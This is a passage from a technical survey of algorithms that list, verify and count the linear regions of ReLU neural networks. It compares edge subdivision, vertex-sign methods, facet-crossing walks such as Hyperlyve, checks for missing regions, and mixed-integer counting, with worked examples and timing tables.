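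All five steps are operations on large arrays, which suit a GPU. Berzins ran the algorithm on a single consumer graphics card, using random networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and 1 to 10 inputs. The algorithm processed millions of vertices and edges in seconds, and in two dimensions it was on average about 20 times faster than SplineCam. In theory, the algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of vertices, but the implementation is slightly slower than that because it sorts the faces to pair them up.

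Memory is the main limit, and Berzins considers the method impractical above eight inputs even for small networks. The method needs a bounded domain so that every edge has two ends, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners before any neuron cuts it. To turn the output into a list of regions, the program also has to fill in the remaining zeros of the sign lists and remove duplicates, which in some of the tests meant grouping up to about a hundred million cells.

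### Recovering every face from the vertices

A list of activation patterns doesn't always show how the regions fit together. Masden proves in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (preprint 2022, published 2025) that two networks can have the same patterns while their regions meet in different ways. Their decision boundaries can even differ in topology, for example in the number of separate parts or holes.

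For almost all weights, the signs of a vertex determine which regions, edges and faces meet there. With such weights, a vertex in d dimensions lies on exactly d bent hyperplanes, so its sign list has d zeros. Replacing all the zeros with + or − in every possible way gives the 2ᵈ regions around the vertex, and replacing only some of them gives the edges and faces. The three-neuron network has three vertices.

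| Vertex | Signs | Patterns of the regions around it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, − | 110, 100, 010, 000 |
| (0, 1) | 0, +, 0 | 111, 110, 011, 010 |
| (1, 0) | +, 0, 0 | 111, 110, 101, 100 |

Together, these three rows contain all seven regions and show which ones share a facet. For example, 111 and 110 border each other because a face with the signs +, +, 0 occurs at (0, 1). Merging activation regions into affine pieces requires this adjacency information, which the rows provide without further linear programs.

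To find the vertices, Masden's algorithm first intersects every set of d hyperplanes from the first layer. For each later layer, it intersects the new hyperplanes with faces of each region found so far. An intersection point counts as a vertex only if its signs for the earlier layers match those of the region, apart from the zeros at the hyperplanes used.

Rounding errors have little effect on this method. A preactivation that should be zero is rarely computed as exactly zero, but the algorithm determines which signs are zero from the hyperplanes it intersected. The other signs are correct as long as the errors are small compared with the size of the regions.

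For random networks, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs. With 40 first-layer neurons, a network with two inputs has 780 pairs of hyperplanes to intersect, while one with eight inputs has about 77 million sets of eight. The method also needs at least as many first-layer neurons as inputs. Otherwise the network's output is constant along some direction and every region extends infinitely far both ways along it, so there are no vertices to find.

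### Choosing a method

The number of inputs usually decides which method is practical. In the table, "Largest runs" describes published experiments, not fixed limits.

| Method | Inputs | Largest runs | Direct output | Parallel running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search (Balestriero and LeCun) | Any number, if there are few enough regions | One layer: 256 neurons with 4 inputs, 128 with 8 | Patterns and inequalities | Separate branches |
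| Work queue (Drammis and colleagues) | At least as many as first-layer neurons | Two layers of 15 neurons, up to 784 inputs | Patterns | 99 workers |
| SplineCam (Humayun and colleagues) | Any number, on a two-dimensional slice | 1,000 neurons in one layer, or VGG16 | Polygons and affine functions | GPU, except for the path search |
| Edge subdivision (Berzins) | Up to about 8 | Four layers of 40 neurons | Vertices and edges with signs | Entirely on a GPU |
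| Vertex signs (Masden) | Few, and no more than first-layer neurons | Small networks with low-dimensional inputs | Vertices with signs, and from them all faces | Separate regions within a layer |

Vertex methods are impractical on the full domain of images, because the box of all possible 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A linear program can describe the same box with only 1,568 inequalities, which is why Drammis and colleagues could list the regions of a network with 784 inputs, provided its hidden layers were very narrow.

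It is better to store only the activation pattern of each region and recompute the region's inequalities and affine function when they are needed, which takes only a few matrix multiplications. In a network with 30 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, a pattern fits into four bytes, so a hundred million patterns take up 400 megabytes. Storing the 30 inequalities of every region in double precision would take about 19 terabytes.

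With two to eight inputs and moderate widths, edge subdivision is the fastest choice when vertices are needed, for instance to draw the regions or compute their volumes. Inequalities are more convenient for checks that use linear programs, and for this reason Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) rule out Berzins's method in *Hyperlyve*. They also argue that neuron-by-neuron searches are hard to run in parallel, so their program finds the cells within each layer by crossing facets. The parallelism objection applies to the work inside one region, where each step depends on the one before. Separate branches are still independent, as the runs with 99 workers show, but extra processors help little until the search has produced enough branches to share among them.

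## Listing regions by crossing from one to the next

An algorithm can start in one region of the full network and cross that region's facets into the neighbouring regions, instead of building every region from the first layer down. Crossing a facet usually changes the state of a single neuron, so the neighbour's activation pattern is easy to find. The algorithm repeats this in every new region until it finds no new regions.

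### The walk

1. Choose an input that does not lie on a boundary and compute its activation pattern. Put the pattern in a queue and in a record of patterns seen.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue and compute the region's inequalities and affine function.
3. For each neuron, solve an LP to find out whether its inequality gives a facet or is redundant.
4. For each facet, flip the bit of the matching neuron. If the new pattern is not in the record, add it to the record and to the queue.
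5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

If the domain is bounded, the LPs also include the domain's inequalities, but the walk never crosses those.

The following walk through the regions of the three-neuron network ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1) starts at the input (0.4, 0.3), which lies in the triangle with pattern 110.

| Region | Neurons that give facets | Neighbours already in the record | New neighbours |
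|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 010, 100, 111 |
| 010 | 1, 2, 3 | 110 | 000, 011 |
| 100 | 1, 2, 3 | 000, 110 | 101 |
| 111 | 1, 2, 3 | 011, 101, 110 | none |
| 000 | 1, 2 | 100, 010 | none |
| 011 | 1, 3 | 111, 010 | none |
| 101 | 2, 3 | 111, 100 | none |

The walk finds all seven regions. The second column has 18 entries and lists each shared facet twice, once from each side, so there are nine shared facets. The impossible pattern 001 differs by one bit from 000, 011 and 101, but the walk never tests it because the inequality for the differing bit is redundant in all three regions.

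The walk reaches every region of a convex domain. A straight segment within the domain joins a point in the starting region to a point in any other region, and it passes through finitely many regions. If it passes between two regions through a corner, where they share no facet, a small shift of its endpoint avoids this. Each region along the segment then shares a facet with the next, so the walk finds them one after another.

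Two regions whose patterns differ in one bit are not always neighbours. Suppose a network with one input has first-layer neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 5), and a second-layer neuron with the preactivation 3 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 5) + 3. The pattern is 011 when x is between −5 and −2, and 111 when x is greater than 1. Only the first bit differs, but the interval from −2 to 1 separates the two regions. The algorithm must therefore find a region's facets before it flips any bits.

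### Three versions of the walk

Joseph Vincent and Mac Schwager introduced the walk in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) to check robots and aircraft that have neural networks in their control systems. Earlier exact methods for computing a network's possible outputs worked layer by layer and gave no usable result until the end. RPM completes one region at a time, so a search for unsafe inputs can stop as soon as it finds one.

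Vincent and Schwager (2022) added a proof of correctness in a longer paper with the same main title, which appeared in a journal in 2025. Their main theorem covers facets where several neurons switch at once. Preactivations are continuous, so one that is nonzero at a point on the facet keeps its sign during a crossing there. Only neurons whose preactivation is zero on the whole facet can switch. RPM recomputes the inequalities of these neurons for the new region and sets their bits to match.

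Replacing the constant −1 in the three-neuron network with 0 shows the difference. The region with x > 0 and y ≤ 0 then has the pattern 101, and the third preactivation there is x. Crossing the line x = 0 switches the first neuron off and makes the third preactivation zero, so the new pattern is 000. Flipping only the first bit would give 001, which no input has.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) combines the walk with the region tree. Its algorithm walks through the first layer's regions, and inside each one it starts a separate walk through the regions that the second layer makes, and so on for deeper layers. The next layer's hyperplanes are fixed within a parent region, so flipping one of that layer's bits reverses one inequality and leaves the layer's other inequalities unchanged.

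Before each walk, Xu and colleagues use LPs to find which hyperplanes cut the parent region inside the domain, and the walk flips only those. In their example, a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons has 91 regions in the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. Only four of the 20 lines cut a smaller box inside the square, so the walk through the box's eight regions tries four flips in each region instead of 20.

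Gaines and Bi walk over the finished regions once and record every shared facet as they go. Their program, which Yarbrough and colleagues call Relucent, therefore returns the whole connectivity graph. The graph has a node for each region and an edge between any two regions that share a facet.

### How many neighbours a region has

Each facet leads to one neighbour, so Gaines and Bi's bound of 2d facets per region, from the first section, also limits the average number of neighbours. To prove this limit, let R be the number of regions and F the number of shared facets. Each shared facet belongs to two regions, so the average is 2F/R, and we need to show that F is at most dR.

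The proof adds the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Suppose the new neuron's bent hyperplane consists of p flat pieces, which meet each other in q places.

- Each piece cuts one region in two, so R grows by p.
- Each piece is also a new shared facet. In each place where two pieces meet, the bent hyperplane crosses an older facet and cuts it in two. So F grows by p + q.
- The pieces are themselves regions in d − 1 dimensions, with q shared facets between them. If the theorem holds in d − 1 dimensions, q is at most (d − 1)p.

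So when R grows by p, F grows by at most p + (d − 1)p = dp, which means F never exceeds dR. The induction starts in one dimension, where every region is an interval with at most two ends.

In the three-neuron network, the first layer makes four quadrants with four shared facets. The third neuron's boundary has three pieces and two corners, which gives 4 + 3 = 7 regions and 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 shared facets. The regions have an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours, which is below the bound of 4.

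The argument works for any width and depth. Gaines and Bi also show that adding neurons to the last layer, or to a new layer after it, always raises the average. For a single layer, the average approaches 2d as the width grows. In their trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons, the average was 3.94 with two inputs, 5.91 with three, 7.85 with four and 9.80 with five.

A region can have many more neighbours than average, up to one per neuron. Every region has at least min(d, n₁) neighbours, where n₁ is the number of neurons in the first layer.

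Regions that contain training data tend to have more than 2d neighbours. Gaines and Bi found this in networks trained on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs) and on Californian house prices. For the two image networks, they examined only the last few layers, which receive 5 and 10 numbers instead of a whole image. They cannot yet explain the pattern. The average over all regions may therefore be lower than the number of facets around a typical input.

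### How far apart two regions can be

The distance between two regions is the smallest number of facets a path between them must cross. The diameter of the connectivity graph is the largest distance between any two regions. Gaines and Bi prove an upper bound on the diameter that does not depend on the number of inputs.

The bound comes from following a straight segment between the two regions. On that segment, the network is a function of one variable, so by the earlier product bound it has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(nₘ + 1) regions there, where n₁ to nₘ are the widths of the hidden layers. The diameter is therefore at most this product minus 1.

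For four layers of 16 neurons, the bound on the diameter is 17⁴ − 1 = 83,520, but trained networks had far smaller diameters. Increasing the number of inputs from two to five raised the average number of regions from about 2,100 to 5 million, while the estimated diameter stayed between 71 and 82.

A small diameter helps parallel programs. If a program processes all the regions in the queue at the same time, it needs at most one more round than the diameter. With 624,000 regions and a diameter of about 76, an average round contains at least 8,000 regions, enough to keep many processors busy. The processors still need to share one record of the patterns seen.

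### What the walk costs

The basic walk solves one LP per neuron in every region. The trained networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons had about 624,000 regions on average, so listing the regions of one such network takes about 40 million LPs (624,000 × 64). At one millisecond per LP, that would take about 11 hours on one processor. Gaines and Bi divided the work among 32 processors and needed up to 12 hours for their largest networks.

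Vincent and Schwager reduce the number of LPs with a bounding box. They first solve 2d LPs to find the smallest box that contains the region. Any inequality that holds throughout the box is redundant, and simple arithmetic can check this. They report that this test can find up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. In the example with 64 neurons, where about 56 inequalities per region are redundant, finding 90% of them would leave about 22 LPs per region, including the eight for the box.

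Unlike the depth-first search in the previous section, the walk must keep its record of patterns in memory until it ends, but the record for 624,000 regions takes up only 5 megabytes.

The tree search with witness points usually needs fewer LPs than the walk. For one layer of 16 neurons with four inputs, the basic walk takes 2,517 × 16 = 40,272 LPs and the tree search takes 6,884. The walk's extra LPs identify each region's facets and neighbours, which are needed to merge activation regions into affine pieces. The walk also starts with the regions around a chosen input, so an unfinished list still covers the area near that input.

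### Hyperlyve: separate walks and no LP per neuron

Yarbrough and colleagues combine RPM's facet crossing with the walks inside parent regions of Xu and colleagues. Their program, Hyperlyve, searches for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system such as a pendulum with a neural controller settles at its resting point. It can also list a network's regions without doing anything else. Inside each parent region, it works as follows:

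1. It computes the next layer's affine preactivations on the parent region and finds a first child region.
2. For each facet of the current child region that is not a facet of the parent, it flips the matching neuron, along with any other neuron in the layer that has the same hyperplane.
3. If the new pattern is not yet in this walk's record, it adds the pattern and solves an LP for the Chebyshev centre of the new region. This is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside.
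4. If the ball's radius is below a small tolerance, it discards the region.
5. Otherwise, it uses an algorithm called Quickhull to find all the facets and vertices of the region together.
6. It adds the region to the walk's queue and also passes it to a pool of workers, where it becomes the parent region for the next layer.

The LP finds the Chebyshev centre by maximising the radius r subject to a·x + r‖a‖ ≤ b for every inequality a·x ≤ b, where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The solver starts from the solution for the previous region, which saves time because the two regions share most of their inequalities.

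Quickhull computes the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. To use it here, the program turns each inequality a·x ≤ b into the point a/(b − a·c), where c is the Chebyshev centre. An inequality whose boundary is far from c becomes a point close to the origin. After the program removes duplicates, an inequality gives a facet exactly when its point is a corner of the convex hull.

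For example, in the box where x and y run from −2 to 2, region 101 of the three-neuron network is the rectangle with 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ y ≤ 0. The point (1.5, −1) is the centre of a largest ball that fits inside it.

| Inequality | Point | Corner of the hull? |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1 | (−2, 0) | yes |
| x ≤ 2 | (2, 0) | yes |
| y ≤ 0 | (0, 1) | yes |
| y ≥ −2 | (0, −1) | yes |
| x ≥ 0 | (−⅔, 0) | no |

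The first four points form a diamond, and the fifth lies inside it, so the constraint x ≥ 0 is redundant. Each side of the diamond corresponds to a vertex of the rectangle, so Quickhull finds the vertices too.

This replaces the 64 LPs per region in the earlier example with roughly one LP and one run of Quickhull for each new region, although the program must also construct the parent regions in the earlier layers. Quickhull becomes slow when there are many inputs. For m inequalities in d dimensions, its worst-case running time grows like m raised to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded down. Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs with a bounding box to be faster for large d.

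The published pseudocode appears to build the new region from the old region's facets, with one inequality reversed. A program that follows this literally can leave out inequalities that were redundant before the crossing but are needed afterwards. For instance, on a line with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2, the inequality x ≤ 1 is redundant for the region left of 0 but bounds the region between 0 and 1. A program should therefore include all the inequalities of the current layer.

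The workers don't need a shared record of patterns, because only one worker runs each walk and, as in the tree search, the walk stays inside one parent region. Each walk passes on regions as it finds them, so other workers can start on the next layer before the walk has finished.

Hyperlyve does not directly record which regions are neighbours across a parent's facet. For typical weights, they are easy to find afterwards by flipping the facet's neuron and looking up the resulting pattern in the finished list.

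### Running times

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and Relucent on a 64-core AMD EPYC processor with up to 128 gigabytes of memory and a one-hour limit per run. The times exclude the time spent starting the programs and compiling code in advance.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM (seconds) | Relucent (seconds) | Hyperlyve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
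| L-Index | 1 | 5 of 128 neurons | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 2 | 4 of 256, 2 of 16, 1 of 8 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Lorenz, Lyapunov function | 3 | 2 of 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny, 3D shape | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
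| SIS6, Lyapunov function | 6 | 3 of 8 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin, aerospace control | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

RPM gave wrong results for the two Lyapunov functions, where many boundaries meet at the origin.

Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as more than 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from comparing it with Relucent on the ACAS Xu network. On the same network, Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM. On the Stanford Bunny network, it was about 19 times faster than RPM and 14 times faster than Relucent.

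RPM or Relucent was faster than Hyperlyve on three of the networks, all with fewer than 750 regions. Hyperlyve took 4.6 seconds on each of these, which suggests a fixed overhead of several seconds. These are the developers' own tests, and the times don't show how much of the gain comes from running on many cores and how much from Quickhull.

The most useful result for planning is that Hyperlyve listed about 6,800 regions per second on the Rejoin network. A walk with one LP per neuron would have needed 3.3 billion LPs on that network. At Hyperlyve's speed, listing 624,000 regions would take about a minute and a half. Listing 4.0 × 10¹³ regions, the earlier upper bound for four layers of 16 neurons with four inputs, would take about 190 years.

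## Checking a list for missing and false regions

A program can return a wrong list without reporting an error. The list may omit regions that exist or include activation patterns that no input produces. The usual causes are rounding errors and boundaries that coincide.

### Thin regions and tolerances

LP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they allow for rounding by accepting solutions that violate an inequality slightly, often by up to 10⁻⁶. Listing programs add their own thresholds. Hyperlyve, for example, discards a region if the largest ball inside it has a radius of at most ε. If ε is too large, the program loses thin regions, and if it is too small, rounding can make an empty region appear to have an interior. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that Hyperlyve finds every region, but their proof doesn't take ε into account.

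Deep networks can have very thin regions. The tent network with 20 layers has about a million pieces between 0 and 1, each about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ wide. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a program would discard all of them.

Dropping a thin region can make a walk miss more of the other regions than a tree search would. Suppose a network with one input has first-layer neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 10⁻⁹). A tree search splits the line at 0 and then tests both halves against the other boundary, so it loses only the tiny interval between the two boundaries. A walk that starts at a negative input has to cross that interval, so if it discards the interval, it never reaches inputs above 10⁻⁹. Hyperlyve flips neurons with the same hyperplane together, so it would then get across only if it treated these two boundaries as identical.

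### Boundaries that coincide

A walk can miss regions when the boundaries of two neurons coincide. For example, the three-layer tent network has eight regions between 0 and 1. In the region just left of x = ½, a first-layer neuron gives the inequality x ≤ ½, and a third-layer neuron with preactivation 2 − 4x gives the same inequality. If the program tests each inequality while keeping all the others, each copy appears redundant because the other implies it. The walk then finds no facet at ½ and returns four regions instead of eight.

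RPM's rule for neurons that switch together handles the crossing, but the program must still recognise the facet. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute RPM's wrong results for the two Lyapunov functions to the many hyperplanes that meet at the origin. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so the origin has to be a vertex. Training ensures this by fixing all first-layer biases at zero.

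Yarbrough and colleagues don't trace the error in RPM any further. One plausible cause is a redundant hyperplane that touches the region at the origin. The maximum in the redundancy test then equals the bound, and a tiny rounding error can make the hyperplane look like a facet. A program for such networks should count a hyperplane as a facet only if the maximum exceeds the bound by a clear margin.

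Duplicate neurons cause a similar problem. Two copies of ReLU(x) always switch together, so no region has one active and the other inactive. But the inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 both hold at x = 0, so a program that checks only for a solution, and not for an interior, will list a false region. *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) reports that identical rows could also give incorrect results in tests of whether regions were bounded. In the same experiments, the basic interior-point solver in the Python library SciPy failed for numerical reasons, while another solver, HiGHS, succeeded.

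A neuron in a later layer can have a constant preactivation throughout a region, for example when all its inputs are inactive. Its inequality then has the form 0·x ≤ b. Vincent and Schwager scale each inequality so that its coefficient vector has length 1, unless that length is 0. If rounding turns a 0 into 10⁻¹⁷, scaling can turn the error into an apparent boundary. Programs should therefore treat such tiny lengths as 0 and leave those inequalities unscaled.

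### Six tests on a small list

The three-neuron network has seven regions in the square where x and y run from −10 to 10:

| Pattern | 000 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

The areas add up to 400, the area of the square. The next table shows the results of six tests on three faulty versions of this list.

| Test | 110 missing | Impossible pattern 001 added | 100 listed twice, 010 missing |
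|---|---|---|---|
| The areas add up to 400 | Fails (399.5) | Passes | Passes |
| All patterns are different | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Each region has an interior point where the network produces its pattern | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The region behind every facet is in the list | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The average number of facets is at most 2d = 4 | Passes (2.5) | Passes (2.25) | Passes (2.57) |
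| 1,000 random inputs all fall in listed regions | Fails with probability 71% | Passes | Almost certainly fails |

No single test detects all three faults. Checking an interior point of every region is the most direct way to find false regions, and this takes only one run of the network per region if the program has stored witness points. The other tests are mainly for finding missing regions.

### Adding up volumes

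Vincent and Schwager define a tessellation as a set of polyhedra that cover the domain and overlap only in sets of zero volume. The volumes of the regions in a correct list must therefore add up to the volume of the domain. Regions with different patterns cannot overlap, so once a program has removed duplicate patterns, any error in the total must make it too small. This test would detect the failed walk through the tent network, where the listed intervals add up to ½ instead of 1.

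Volumes are much less useful for finding tiny regions. In five dimensions, consider a simplex (the counterpart of a triangle) with five edges of length 0.001 that meet at right angles. Its volume is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the box from −10 to 10 has a volume of 3.2 million, so omitting the simplex doesn't change the total computed in double precision. The regions that tolerances remove are often too small for this test to detect.

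Computing volumes also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Ponomarchuk and colleagues cite approximation methods that take on the order of N·d⁴ steps for a region with N inequalities and d inputs. That is about 260,000 steps for 64 inequalities and 8 inputs, but more than 10¹³ for 30 inequalities and 784 inputs. Computing exact volumes is #P-hard when the number of dimensions is not fixed.

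### Comparing counts with known values

A one-layer network in general position has exactly R(n, d) regions across the whole input space, so comparing the length of the list with R(n, d) can reveal a single missing region of any size.

Gaines and Bi report average counts for one-layer networks with 4, 8 and 16 neurons and two to five inputs. Ten of the twelve averages match the formula exactly. The other two, both for 16 neurons, are slightly too low.

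| Inputs | Formula | Reported mean | Standard deviation | A pattern of errors that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 697 | 696.80 | 0.45 | One of 5 runs missed one region |
| 5 | 6,885 | 6,884.87 | 0.35 | Two of 15 runs missed one region each |

Gaines and Bi don't discuss the shortfall, so the last column is inferred from the averages. Without errors, both standard deviations would be zero.

Solver tolerance could explain why individual regions are missing. When d + 1 hyperplanes nearly meet at a point, they enclose a tiny simplex. In each region next to the simplex, relaxing the shared inequality moves the LP optimum past the shared facet by only the simplex's height from that facet. If all of these heights are below the tolerance, the walk finds none of the facets that lead into the simplex.

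The number of shared facets provides another exact check. For one layer in general position it is

C(n, 1) + 2C(n, 2) + … + dC(n, d),

which is 31,056 for 16 neurons and five inputs.

Networks with zero biases need a different formula. If n hyperplanes pass through the origin but are otherwise in general position, they make 2R(n − 1, d − 1) regions. A copy of one hyperplane, shifted away from the origin, meets every region on its side of the original, because those regions are cones. The other n − 1 hyperplanes cut the copy into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, one for each region, and the opposite side has the same number of regions. The first layer of the Lorenz network, with 24 neurons and three inputs, should make 554 regions, compared with 2,325 in general position.

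One-layer tests cannot reveal mistakes in how a program passes information to later layers, such as recording every uncut neuron as inactive. Deep networks with known region counts are better for finding these mistakes. A tent network with k layers should give 2ᵏ regions between 0 and 1, and it is a demanding test because it has boundaries that coincide.

### Checking neighbours

The limit of 2d on the average number of neighbours is a weak test for missing regions, as the small example shows. It is better at detecting when a program mistakes redundant inequalities for facets. In a network with four inputs and 64 neurons, counting every inequality as a facet would give an average of 64, far above the limit of 8.

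By Gaines and Bi's lower bound, each region has at least min(d, n₁) neighbours. The bound assumes general position and the whole input space, because the walls of a box can cut a region off from its neighbours. Checking a list against the bound can miss errors. If the triangle 110 is missing from the small list, every remaining region still has two listed neighbours, which is the minimum.

A stronger test is to cross every facet and look up the pattern on the other side. If the triangle is missing, three facets lead to a pattern that is not in the list. The test is most useful for lists from a tree search, because a walk already crosses facets to build its list. The test can find a region hidden by the solver's tolerance only if it uses a smaller tolerance or more precise arithmetic than the original program.

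### Random inputs and random lines

Random inputs can test the list in any number of dimensions. The program runs the network on each input, looks up the resulting pattern in the list and compares the stored formula with the network's output. If m uniformly random inputs all fall in listed regions, we can be 95% confident that the missing regions occupy less than about 3/m of the domain, or three millionths for a million inputs. The test gives almost no information about the number of missing regions, since thousands of tiny ones could fit into that share.

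Random inputs also leave small listed regions untested, so each stored formula needs its own check. The program can compare the formula's output with the network's at d + 1 points of the region that do not lie in a common hyperplane, or compare both the output and its gradient at one interior point. Comparing only the outputs at one point is not enough, because many affine functions have the same value there.

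A random line is more likely than a random point to hit a thin region. In the square above, a random point lands in the triangle with probability 0.125%, but a horizontal line at a random height crosses it with probability 5%. The method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds all the pieces along a line exactly, apart from rounding, and often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. It solves no linear programs, so it also gives a check that doesn't rely on an LP solver.

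### The network that actually runs

The list describes a network that calculates with real numbers, but the network on a computer rounds after almost every operation. In the three-neuron network at x = 10⁻⁹ and y = 1, the exact third preactivation is 10⁻⁹, so the neuron is active and the pattern is 111. In single precision, 1 + 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so the preactivation becomes 0 and the pattern is 110. The outputs differ by only 10⁻⁹, but a comparison of patterns would report an error.

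When a random input produces an unlisted pattern, the program should repeat the calculation with higher precision before reporting a missing region. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the pattern of an input close to a boundary.

A result about the exact network also holds for the running network if its margin is larger than the rounding error. For example, if the list is used to prove that an output stays at least 0.01 below a safety limit, and rounding changes the output by at most 0.0001, the running network also stays below the limit. Some properties have no margin at certain inputs. The condition that a Lyapunov function decreases over time becomes an equality at the origin, so Yarbrough and colleagues do not check it for inputs whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value.

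### When to use exact fractions

Rational arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds them. Every floating-point weight is already a fraction, so converting it introduces no error. Tropicalnn.jl, a library by Lezeau and colleagues, analyses networks symbolically using the computer algebra system OSCAR.

But the fractions get longer with each layer. A single-precision weight has 24 significant bits. After four layers, the coefficients of a region's formula can need around 100 bits, or more if the weights differ greatly in size. Solving for a vertex with five inputs can multiply that length by about five. These calculations are much slower than floating-point operations and don't suit GPUs.

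Exact arithmetic also preserves rounding errors in the stored weights. Suppose three copies of a neuron have outgoing weights 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, which should cancel. Double precision cannot store these numbers exactly, and the stored values add up to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Rational arithmetic keeps this remainder, so the next neuron may have a boundary that the designer never intended. To remove the remainder, one has to enter the intended fractions instead of the stored weights.

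It takes less computation to use floating-point arithmetic for the search and fractions only for doubtful cases, such as regions whose radius is close to the threshold. A region exists if one interior point satisfies its inequalities when checked in exact arithmetic. To confirm that a region is empty, one can find multiples of its inequalities that add up to a contradiction. For example, adding x ≤ 0 and 10⁻⁹ ≤ x gives 10⁻⁹ ≤ 0, which is false.

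Fractions are worth using when a proof depends on the exact list, or when boundaries coincide by design, as in networks with zero biases. They are unnecessary for estimating the average number of regions in trained networks, where one missing region in 6,885 makes no practical difference.

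## Counting or sampling when the full list is out of reach

When a network has too many regions to list, a program can count them without storing them, estimate a lower bound on their number, or list only some of them. Of the methods below, only the first gives the exact total, and it is slow.

### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Serra and colleagues write a ReLU network on a bounded domain as such a program. Each neuron gets a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with preactivation u, the constraints are

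u = h − g

0 ≤ h ≤ Hz

0 ≤ g ≤ G(1 − z)

z = 0 or z = 1.

Here H and G are constants at least as large as the maximum values of u and −u, respectively, on the domain. If z = 1, then g = 0, so h = u and u ≥ 0. If z = 0, then h = 0, so u ≤ 0. In both cases, h = ReLU(u). The next layer's preactivations are affine functions of these outputs, so the constraints for all neurons together describe the whole network.

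When u is 0, z can take either value, so the program could count impossible patterns. For example, if the constant −1 in the three-neuron network ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1) were 0, the program would accept the impossible pattern 001. Serra and colleagues prevent this with an extra variable f and the constraint f ≤ h + H(1 − z) for every neuron. The solver maximises f and counts a pattern only if f can be positive, which requires every active neuron to have a positive output.

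In this extra constraint, H must be positive even for a neuron that is never active. For example, the third neuron's preactivation is at most 0 in the box where x and y run from −½ to ½. Setting H = 0 would keep f from being positive, so the solver would count no regions instead of four.

The solver searches by branch and bound. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary LP. It then fixes one z to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and drops a branch when its LP has no solution with positive f. A solver normally stops once it has found the best solution, but for counting it continues through the same tree and collects every pattern with positive f. If it finishes, it gives the exact number of activation regions in the domain, including any without an interior. As with the listing algorithms, an unfinished search gives a lower bound.

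Unlike the region tree, this search can keep branches that contain no region. Suppose u = 0 and H = G = 10. With z = ½, the LP allows h = g = 5, although the true output is 0. Smaller constants reduce this error. Interval arithmetic quickly gives valid constants by adding the largest possible contribution of each input, but it treats the inputs as independent. If x is between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 20 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), while the true maximum is 10. Solving two more LPs per neuron, one for each constant, can give tighter values.

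Today people use this encoding mainly to solve optimisation problems that include a trained network. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, report that even leading solvers can handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers. The encoding's constants can grow exponentially with depth, and running time typically grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. They modified the three networks embedded in a chemical-engineering problem to have fewer regions, which cut the solving time by 40% to 50% and kept the solutions within 1% of the reference. Better solvers may help with particular networks, but Stargalla and colleagues showed that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer.

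### Halving the number of patterns at random

The same program can give a lower bound on the number of regions without visiting them all. A parity constraint requires the number of active neurons in a random set of k to be even or odd, with a fair coin flip deciding which. Each pattern satisfies the constraint with probability ½, so each constraint removes half of the remaining patterns on average. If some patterns usually survive many constraints, there must have been many patterns before any constraints were added.

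The following run uses the seven patterns of the three-neuron network, with k = 2.

| Constraint added | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| None | 000, 100, 010, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| z₁ + z₃ is even | 000, 010, 101, 111 |
| z₂ + z₃ is odd | 010, 101 |
| z₁ + z₂ is even | None |

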